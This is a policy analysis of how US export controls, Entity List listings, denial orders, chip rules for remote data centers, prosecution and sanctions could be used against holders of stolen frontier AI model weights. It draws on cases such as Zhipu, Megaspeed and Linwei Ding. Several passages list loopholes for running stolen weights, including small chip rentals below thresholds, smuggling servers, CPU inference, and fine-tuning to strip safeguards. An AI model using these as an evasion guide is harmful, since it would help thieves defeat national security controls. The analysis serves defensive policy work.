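A listing normally covers all items subject to the EAR. Many AI chips are American designs made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A chip that is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so BIS needs a foreign direct product rule to control the sale.

In October 2022 BIS wrote such a rule for selected companies on the Entity List, marking their entries with Footnote 4. Suppliers need a license to provide a Footnote 4 company with foreign-made electronics if the maker used certain American technology, software or manufacturing equipment. They also need one for parts that they know will go into equipment for that company. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, the license requirement covers most modern chips, wherever they are made. BIS uses other footnotes for other groups, such as Huawei's companies.

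BIS decides case by case whether to add Footnote 4 to a listing. It did not add the footnote for Zhipu, nor for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in November 2026. The Megaspeed decision led to an argument about whether that listing had any effect.

### What happens to a copy the listed party already has

A party on the Entity List keeps its copy of the weights and needs no license to run the model on its own computers, because doing so is not an export. Others need a license to sell it more chips, spare parts or commercial software subject to the EAR, or to send it a newer version of the stolen model.

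A listing restricts what goes to the listed party much more than what comes from it. The license requirement applies when that party is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, all of whom are on the receiving side. A thief on the list could therefore send EAR99 weights to an unlisted company in Dubai without breaching the listing. He would, however, need a license to move his own copy from Frankfurt to Dubai, because he would be the recipient. The listing does not affect the weights if they count as published.

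A cloud company can also rent machines to a listed customer unless some other rule forbids it, because BIS does not treat that as an export. Many companies will refuse anyway, and few banks or large suppliers want the legal risk of such a customer. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that BIS says "transactions of any nature" with a listed party carry a red flag.

The best precedent for listing a company accused of theft is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed memory chip maker that BIS listed in October 2018. Days later, American prosecutors announced charges that it had conspired to steal designs from Micron. The listing could not take back any designs Jinhua already had, but Jinhua needed American machines and the engineers who maintained them. Once these suppliers withdrew, its plans for mass production collapsed within months. BIS had been able to act years before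 a court looked at the evidence. A federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, but the acquittal did not remove it from the list.

Someone who has stolen a finished model needs much less from American suppliers than Jinhua did, because Jinhua had to build and run a factory. The holder of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and may already own them.

Listing works best against a holder that wants to use the model on a large scale, such as a foreign technology company that received the weights from its government or a customer that passed on a copy it held lawfully. It does little against thousands of people who downloaded a leaked file, because BIS would have to name each of them and most buy ordinary computers in shops.

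### Zhipu, listed in January 2025

Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, makes the GLM family of language models. BIS announced in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it was listing Zhipu and nine related companies because they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS did not give an example of a military project. Suppliers would need a license for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial.

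Zhipu replied that the listing would not have a big effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Seventeen months later, in mid-June 2026, it released GLM-5.2 with open weights, under a license that lets people use and change the model freely. The National Law Review reports that evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the same department as BIS, called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. In July they rated it about level overall with an American model released about six months earlier.

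Zhipu's prediction seems to have been right, and the listing clearly didn't stop it from building strong models. It is harder to tell whether the listing slowed the company down, because nobody knows how good GLM-5.2 would have been without it, and a six-month lag could have many causes.

The listing also added little to existing restrictions. The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese companies since October 2022, so Zhipu already could not legally buy them when it was listed in January 2025. The listing mainly extended the restrictions to ordinary American products, such as commercial software and weaker chips made in the United States. Zhipu could still use chips it already owned, buy Chinese ones, or rent computing power in another country. A listing also does not stop a company from distilling American models. GLM-5.2 is therefore good evidence that listing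 adds little when the company is Chinese and the government already restricts the most important supplies, but weak evidence against listing in general.

The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the list against stolen weights. Training models, as Zhipu did, takes far more computing than running a stolen one for a few users. If a listing left Zhipu with enough chips to train GLM-5.2, a similar company would probably have enough to run a stolen model for its own engineers or its government, though it might struggle to offer the model to millions of customers.

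An American who downloads GLM-5.2 sends nothing to Z.ai and so does not breach the listing. Downloading a stolen American model that Z.ai had published would not breach it either.

### Megaspeed and Apex, listed in November 2026

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. The case involves chips rather than weights, but it shows how long a listing can take even when BIS knows the suspect's name and address.

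MeriTalk and CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* give the main dates:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records.
- In June 2025 its agents inspected a site with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.
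- On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had still not listed the company.
- On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms.

Bessent spoke out shortly after the press reported that American authorities suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Huang had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive and had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts later said Commerce still had to explain to Congress why the listing took so long.

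The delay may have occurred because investigators wanted more evidence, though BIS needs only reasonable cause. Trade diplomacy is another possible reason. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Commerce had not added any companies to the list since October 2025, and the United States and China agreed a trade truce soon after that. The committee's 30-day deadline can't explain the delay, and neither can a wish to keep the investigation secret, since Megaspeed knew about it by June 2025.

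The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 interview. Nvidia's refusal to sell reduced the harm from that delay, but it did not bind resellers or other manufacturers. A similar delay would be worse with stolen weights. In mid-2026, NIST's evaluators put the best Chinese open-weight models only about six to eight months behind the American frontier, so if BIS took 17 months to list the holder of a stolen model, anyone might by then be able to download one just as good.

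#### Alibaba's objection

One of the seven firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. CNA reports that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity, and had received a claim on some of their assets as security. A person familiar with the matter told CNA that such prepayments are common in the data center business.

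Alibaba called the listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and promised to use every legal means to protect its rights. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times pointed out that the rule did not describe any specific violation by Apex, and quoted an analyst who objected that the United States was restricting companies based on presumed risk.

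The complaint is accurate, but it does not show that BIS broke its own rules. BIS cited a significant risk that the firms were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, which is enough under section 744.11 even if Apex has never diverted one. This low standard would let BIS act on incomplete intelligence in the days after a theft. It also makes mistakes more likely, and the unanimity rule makes them hard to correct.

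Alibaba is unlikely to win in court, because ECRA shields BIS's decisions from most ordinary challenges. The Chinese textile maker that lost in the Washington appeals court in 2022 was also challenging an Entity List entry. Global Times notes that in October a federal judge blocked some Pentagon restrictions on Alibaba, but those followed from its place on a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies.

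#### The missing footnote

BIS did not give Megaspeed or the other six firms a Footnote 4 designation. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, called this a shocking omission that left the rule with "ZERO effect", according to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He argued that without the footnote Megaspeed could keep buying Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia develops them in the United States but has TSMC make the vast majority in Taiwan.

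BIS already has a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR. It applies worldwide, whoever the buyer is, and BIS kept it when it revised its chip controls on 19 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the best Nvidia and AMD chips were therefore subject to the EAR before Megaspeed was listed, and that the listing applies to them. McGuire acknowledged that the new chip controls require a license for shipments to companies like Megaspeed in Southeast Asia. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse the license.

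That reply is convincing for the best chips, so "zero effect" is an exaggeration, but McGuire is still right about less powerful hardware. Tom's Hardware accepts that Megaspeed may be able to buy some foreign-made AI chips below the performance limits, as well as networking chips and other data center equipment. McGuire thought the omission could be an oversight or deliberate.

The gap matters more for someone with a stolen model than for Megaspeed. A company that trains frontier models wants the fastest chips available, but someone who holds a finished model can run it on weaker chips, especially if it is quantized, by accepting slower answers. BIS should therefore add Footnote 4 whenever it lists someone for holding stolen weights, which takes only a few words in the rule.

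Megaspeed still has the hardware it bought before the listing, just as a thief would still have the stolen weights, though spare parts will be harder to get. The biggest threat to its existing business may come from Malaysia, whose trade ministry said it would advise all the country's data center operators not to provide the seven firms with infrastructure, space or services. The American listing does not require this, and BIS has no power to order a Malaysian data center operator to switch off a customer's machines. If a stolen model were running on rented computers abroad, the host country's response would probably matter more than the BIS rule.

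### Subsidiaries and successor companies

A listing applies to the named party, and traditionally not to its legally separate subsidiaries. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that Chinese companies benefited from this. After BIS listed the server maker Inspur Group in 2023, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. One subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address about two kilometers from its parent's. BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, about two years after the parent. The same round included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, partly because of its large AI models.

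On 30 September 2025 BIS tried to end this practice with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the holdings of several listed owners are added together, so stakes of 30 and 20 percent are enough. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, even if a listed party appoints the whole board.

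The rule was in force for only about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) confirms that BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will return unchanged after that date unless BIS acts again. As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary is therefore once again free of its parent's restrictions.

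China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). If a large Chinese company held a stolen model, the committee would face similar pressure to put trade first, and the state of the negotiations might matter more than the evidence about the theft.

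The Affiliates Rule would help in a weights case if the thief gave the file to a sister company, but not against a new company with different owners. After BIS listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives started another firm, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025. The founders had to recruit staff and win over suppliers before they could replace Sugon. Stolen weights are easier to move, because the holder could send a full copy to an unrelated company in an afternoon.

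BIS can deal with such successors through a narrower power in section 744.11. It can tell exporters that they need a license to supply a particular company because of an unacceptable risk that the company is an agent, front or shell for a listed party, or is helping one get around its restrictions. The company doesn't have to share ownership with the listed party, but BIS has to find it first.

### Faster steps

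Without waiting for a public listing, BIS can send an is-informed letter under section 744.11 that requires a license for supplies to a named party, on the same grounds as a listing. The End-User Review Committee can list the party later, but it may still have to agree to the letter, because BIS's rules tie decisions under this section to the committee's. Unlike the military-intelligence provision that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited to Anthropic in June 2026, section 744.11 does not require a link to a foreign army or spy agency, so BIS could use it to stop chip sales to a criminal group.

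A temporary denial order goes further. Section 766.24 of the EAR lets BIS ask the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement to suspend a person's export privileges without warning that person first. No other department has to agree. The order can work quickly, and it differs from a listing in ways that matter for a stolen file:

| | Entity List entry | Temporary denial order |
|---|---|---|
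| What BIS must show | Reasonable cause to believe that the party endangers national security or foreign policy interests | That the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation of export law |
| Can it name Americans? | No | Yes |
| Is it illegal to acquire the exported file from the party? | Not because of the listing | Yes, under the standard terms |
| How long it lasts | Until the committee removes the name | Usually up to 180 days, with renewals |

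The third row shows the main advantage of a denial order. The order normally forbids other people to acquire from the denied person any item subject to the EAR that has left the United States, or to help someone else do so. It also forbids them to install, maintain, repair, modify or test such an item for that person. A buyer in Dubai who took the weights from the thief would break the order, and so would a contractor who fine-tuned the model for the thief. Because the order can name Americans, BIS could also use it against an insider in California who still has a copy.

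BIS has often issued these orders, mostly in aviation. In April 2022 it issued them against three Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, which had flown American-made planes into Russia without the newly required licenses. The airlines kept flying the planes. BIS has also repeatedly renewed an order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008, and Mahan still flies. These orders make it riskier for foreign companies to supply and repair the planes, but BIS can't ground them. A stolen model doesn't need spare parts, so an order against someone who runs it on his own computers would have less effect than one against an airline.

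The requirement that a violation be imminent is harder to meet with weights than with planes. BIS does not have to say exactly when the violation will happen, and it can argue from the circumstances that one is likely, for example because an earlier violation was deliberate and covert. But the person must be about to break some rule. Now that BIS has removed ECCN 4E091, a thief who holds EAR99 weights in Dubai and plans to sell them to an ordinary company in Germany may not be about to break one.

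If the stolen weights need no license, BIS may have to put the thief on the Entity List before it can use a denial order to restrict what he does with his copy. Once he was listed, anyone who supplied him with an item subject to the EAR without a license would break the regulations, and so would he if he moved his copy to another country without one. Evidence that he was planning to obtain such an item or move his copy would be grounds for a denial order.

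## Cutting off the chips needed to run stolen weights

To use stolen weights, a thief needs computers that can read them from fast memory and do a very large number of calculations with them for every word of a reply. The thief has to buy or rent these computers, and BIS has some control over who gets them.

Chip controls also avoid most of the legal doubts about controlling the weights, because BIS would be restricting American chips. They are therefore especially important after a public leak, when BIS may have no authority over the weights.

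BIS last tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026, in the interim final rule that also removed ECCN 4E091. An interim final rule takes effect while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. A thief who can't buy chips might well turn to the same data centers to run stolen weights, although the rule's stated aim is unrelated to weight theft.

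### What the November 2026 rule requires

Until November, BIS restricted the purchase of advanced AI chips much more than their rental. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers needed a license to send these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

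But a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could apparently rent one in Malaysia, because BIS had long advised that providing computing power is not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as a result.

BIS has added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to any foreign data center that the supplier knows gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

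Several details determine how much the control covers:

- **Counting.** BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies get at a data center, directly or through intermediaries. It also adds up "linked" data centers, which share workloads as a single system. If an operator rents out 400 H100s to a Chinese company in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia, and the two sites share work, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the control applies.
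- **Customer checks.** The supplier must find out how the data center screens its customers, including who owns them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before shipping.
- **Later changes.** An operator may buy chips for permitted customers and later rent them to restricted companies. BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even if it did not import the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
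- **Existing services.** Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no license exceptions. It excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, so the exclusion would not cover a stolen language model.

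The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Suppliers to companies there that are headquartered in the United States don't need a license if they send BIS monthly reports. Legal 500 puts the number of countries for which exporters need licenses at about 45, but the requirement is stricter for some than for others. For example, BIS presumes it will approve most shipments to the United Arab Emirates.

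BIS can add countries to the list. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), BIS can also tell companies, by letter or public notice, that they need a license for specified items because of an unacceptable risk that the items will end up in a data center above the threshold.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control remote access, and Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's best answer is that it controls the chips, which are plainly subject to the EAR, and that a new use for a chip is a recognized kind of transfer. This is a stronger position than Commerce had in June, when it treated typing a question to Fable 5 as an export. The argument is weaker when an Indonesian operator takes on a new customer, because the operator doesn't move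 anything. The operator may still comply because it wants its next shipment of chips.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

A data center reaches the threshold with 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review's figures. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it takes 334. The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP per year that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer receive without a license.

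Someone who only wants to run a finished model needs far fewer chips. The chips mainly need enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte file. Together they have a TPP of 205,816, less than 2 percent of the threshold.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them are enough. Quantizing the file to half a byte per parameter lowers the number again:

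| Size of the file | Chip | Chips needed to hold it | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | H100 | 13 | 205,816 | 1.7% |
| 1 terabyte | H200 | 8 | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 500 gigabytes | H100 | 7 | 110,824 | 0.9% |
| 500 gigabytes | H200 | 4 | 63,328 | 0.5% |

These numbers are minimums because the model also needs working memory to keep track of each conversation, and 13 H100s would leave only 40 gigabytes for it. Suppliers usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so a thief would probably use two servers, which would leave 280 gigabytes free.

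Two servers would be fast enough for a small group. An H100 can read up to 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so the 16 in two servers can read the whole file about 54 times per second. If the model uses all its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), it could produce at most 54 tokens, or about 40 words, per second in one conversation. Real speeds are lower but still faster than people read. The chips can also process many conversations in the same pass through the weights.

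### Who exceeds the threshold

The threshold is low enough to matter for training. At most 757 H100s fit under it, and even running nonstop at full speed, they would need more than four years to do 10^26 operations, the size of training run at which ECCN 4E091 started to apply. That is too long for any company that wants to compete at the frontier.

The threshold also matters for a company that wants to offer a stolen model to the public. It leaves room for 47 copies on 16 H100s each. If each copy could handle 50 conversations at once, an assumption for illustration, about 2,350 people could use the model at the same time. A popular chatbot needs far more capacity, so its operator would have to apply for a license and tell BIS about its customers. A ministry or an army research institute could manage with less capacity.

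The threshold does little to stop a thief from adapting the model. A billion tokens of text, roughly 750 million words, is plenty for removing a model's safeguards or specializing it in attacking computers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a one-trillion-parameter model on that much text takes 6 × 10^21 operations. The same 757 H100s could do that in a little over two hours at full speed.

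A small group that rents 16 chips could fall outside section 744.24 in several ways. A criminal group based in Europe, for example, may not be a restricted company. The group could also rent machines in the United States, since the rule covers only foreign data centers, according to the National Law Review, though BIS could still write to the American cloud company under section 744.6. Even a Chinese group could stay below the threshold by choosing a data center with few other Chinese customers.

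An older control may cover some of these cases. BIS now says that section 744.23 has applied since 2023 to chips exported for a data center if a restricted company uses more than half of the data center's computing power. The test appears to have no minimum size, so it could apply to a tiny data center that a Chinese intelligence service rents through a front company. But the service could avoid the test by renting 16 chips in a data center that has 10,000. Operators may also dispute BIS's reading, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

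If the data center is already above the threshold because of its other restricted customers, the operator needs a license. BIS could attach conditions to the license, such as requiring the operator to report any customer it finds running a named stolen model. Without such conditions, the license might cover the thief's rental along with everyone else's.

### Khawam's argument about chokepoints

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, argues that these controls can still work after weights become public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a supply that many people need and only a few can provide. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, so the argument depends heavily on how many chips a dangerous use requires.

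Some dangerous uses need a lot of computing power. Suppose a government wants to run 10,000 copies of an AI agent at once to look for weaknesses in foreign computer systems. At 50 agents for every 16 H100s, it needs 3,200 chips, more than four times the threshold. If it can get only 800, it has to cut the operation by three quarters or take four times as long. Defenders could use the extra time to repair their systems.

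Other uses need very few chips. A group that wants help with a biological weapon might have 1,000 conversations of 10,000 words each. Two servers could produce this text in about three days, even running one conversation at a time, so chip controls are poorly suited to this danger. BIS already controls exports of certain pathogens and laboratory equipment, and those controls would probably do more, because the group still has to make the weapon.

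Khawam's argument is therefore right for harms that grow with the amount of computing, but much weaker for harms that a single good answer could cause. It is also stronger when a state steals a model and wants to use it widely than when thousands of people download a leaked copy, because most of those people live in countries where they can buy chips freely.

Critics doubt that chip controls can constrain even large users. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market, and concludes that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on computing power for training and on access to inference (running finished models). A July 2026 essay in Lawfare argues that three years of chip restrictions did not give the United States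 a lasting lead over China, and that the gap narrowed. It adds that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

The OpenRouter figure measures popularity, which depends partly on price, so it is poor evidence of how much the chip controls slowed anyone down. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips and use overseas data centers to avoid the controls. This suggests the controls are a real obstacle, since companies would hardly take that trouble if they had enough good chips at home, but it also shows that some companies get around them.

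These critics are mostly asking whether controls can decide which country leads in AI. After a theft, BIS has the more modest goal of slowing the use of one model until others catch up or defenders are ready. Just Security doubts that controls can decide who leads but accepts that they may gain time, which would be useful if the stolen model were only six to eight months ahead of models anyone can download.

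### Other ways to get enough chips

Export rules do not disable chips already in use. BIS claims authority over the later use of chips in foreign data centers, but it can't enforce that in China, where companies bought many Nvidia chips before BIS restricted them.

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this reopened a legal path for sales of the H200. A single server with eight H200s can hold the one-terabyte file. The rule's conditions include that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and that the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users.

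These conditions limit the total number of chips but not what a licensed buyer runs on them. The screening requirement would help if BIS had put the holder of the weights on the Entity List, because the buyer would then know to refuse that holder, but it would not help if the buyer itself held the weights.

Smuggling is also easier at this scale. Megaspeed's affiliates imported enough Nvidia hardware to attract investigators, but two H100 servers, at about 130 kilograms each, would fit in a van. License requirements for Malaysia and Singapore make large diversions harder to hide, but a thief needs only one small shipment, and officials can't inspect them all.

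China also makes its own AI chips. The November rule tightened controls on advanced chips that Chinese companies design and have made at foreign factories, but it doesn't stop production inside China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the file. In June 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a small number for a country that wants to train many frontier models, but enough to hold 25,000 copies of the file. Chinese chips have been harder to use because most AI software was written for Nvidia's, though a state with a stolen frontier model would have good reason to adapt the software.

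Someone with little money can use a smaller version of the model. He could quantize it further, with some loss of quality, or distill it into a much smaller model that runs on one or two chips. How much dangerous ability remains depends on the model, and only testing can show it.

Someone who steals weights may not need AI chips. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, described a computer costing about $6,000 that ran DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, from ordinary server memory. It produced six to eight tokens per second. It could run that fast because R1 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, and a model that used all of them would be much slower. BIS's rule on advanced chips does not cover ordinary server processors, and controlling them would affect most of the world's businesses.

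### Using the chip rules after a theft

BIS could restrict chips before it knows who has the weights, which it can't do with the Entity List because it has to know whom to list. But its new power to send notices under section 744.24 is of limited use here. The power applies only if there is a risk that the chips will go to a data center above the threshold, and a thief with 16 chips doesn't need a data center that large.

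BIS could lower the threshold, which it can reconsider during the comment period. A limit of 200,000 TPP would cover anyone from a restricted country who rents 13 H100s. It would also require a license for nearly every data center with a Chinese customer of any size, even though many of these customers train harmless models. Most operators would probably stop serving such customers. BIS might accept that for a few months after the theft of an exceptionally dangerous model, but the lower limit would be a poor permanent rule, and it would still miss thieves from other countries.

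A narrower option is to control chips, with no minimum and no list of countries, when a supplier or operator knows someone will use them to run a particular stolen model. BIS could describe the model as it would in a letter to a cloud company, and exempt researchers. The control would depend on what operators know. They can see how many chips a customer rents and how steadily it uses them, but many ordinary companies keep 16 chips busy day and night, so usage alone would not identify the thief.

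The customer records that the November rule calls for may help investigators more than the rule's threshold does. Before the rule, a data center in Southeast Asia had less reason to ask who ultimately owned a small customer. Now its chip supplier needs that information before the next shipment. If intelligence agencies learn that a front company has the weights, those records might show where it rents machines.

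Commerce also has some leverage over governments that do not cooperate. According to The Vanguard USA, the department will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond by restricting imports or adding names to the Entity List. Malaysia has said that its data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These figures can reveal a large hidden data center, but they would probably not reveal two servers, which use about as much electricity as a few homes with electric heating.

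## Prosecution, Treasury sanctions and other governments

Someone who runs a stolen model on two servers may never need another American product, so the Entity List and chip rules may hardly affect him. But he may still use a bank, travel abroad or have partners who earn dollars. The Justice Department can prosecute him, the State and Treasury Departments can cut him off from the American financial system, and police in another country can seize a computer that BIS can't. Most of these powers apply whether or not the weights need an export license.

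### Criminal and civil penalties

A person who willfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties for each violation of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department raised the fixed sum to $374,474 in January 2025 to adjust for inflation. If BIS valued the one-terabyte file at $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, the civil penalty for a single unlicensed transfer could reach $156 million.

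Penalties of this size work on companies with property in the United States. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. Such penalties matter much less to a hacker whose government protects him. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and neither country hands over its own citizens. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial.

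Suspects sometimes travel to a country that will extradite them. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, when he went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. He was extradited to the United States, where a judge sentenced him in 2022 to 20 years in prison.

Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This is a problem for export charges, because a country that does not control model weights may see no crime in moving them from Frankfurt to Dubai. Hacking and theft of trade secrets are crimes almost everywhere, so American prosecutors would probably build their case on those and add an export charge if they could:

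| Offense | What prosecutors must prove, in brief | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Export violation | The defendant willfully broke a license requirement or another export rule | 20 years |
| Economic espionage | He stole a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | He stole a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
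| Hacking to obtain valuable information | He entered a computer without authorization and took the information | 5 years for a first offense |

Weights count as a trade secret only if the developer took reasonable measures to protect them. That standard has never required security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, though a defendant could cite the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level. An older gap in the law would have been a bigger obstacle to prosecution. In 2012 a federal appeals court freed Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because the bank only used the software internally and never sold it. Closed weights also stay on the developer's machines, so a defendant could have made a similar argument about them. Congress amended the law later that year to cover secrets used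 in services as well as products.

Prosecutors may also run out of time, because they generally have five years after a crime to bring these charges and a developer may discover the theft late.

### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputers, is the most useful American case to compare with a theft of weights. He took designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work together but, as far as the charges show, no weights.

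Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. The indictment alleges that Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned, about 19 months after the first one.

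Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025, according to The Indian Express's *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, three years and eight months after his first upload of the stolen files.

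Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in compensation for the theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction.

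Chhabria had no doubt about the theft, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. But he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors used Ding's application to a government-backed talent program to show his motives, but it dates from late 2023, after the uploads. An insider who sells weights to a private company or a broker could make the same defense, even if the buyer works for a government.

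Chhabria's sentence was short, though above the standard range of zero to six months. It is a poor guide to what a weights thief would get, because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss. Judges may measure that loss by what the secret cost to develop, which would be a very large figure for a frontier model.

The charges did not involve export law. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so Google could show him its technology without making a deemed export. Uploading the files from California to Google's own cloud did not necessarily send them abroad. Trade secret law covered the copying itself, and would also cover the copying of weights.

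### Freezing a holder's assets

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and freeze the property of people connected with it. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists those people. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015 and later presidents amended, lets OFAC list foreign persons for serious hacking. OFAC can also list someone who uses trade secrets abroad for profit, knowing that hackers stole them, if the theft significantly threatens national security. This second ground would fit a company that received stolen weights from an intelligence service.

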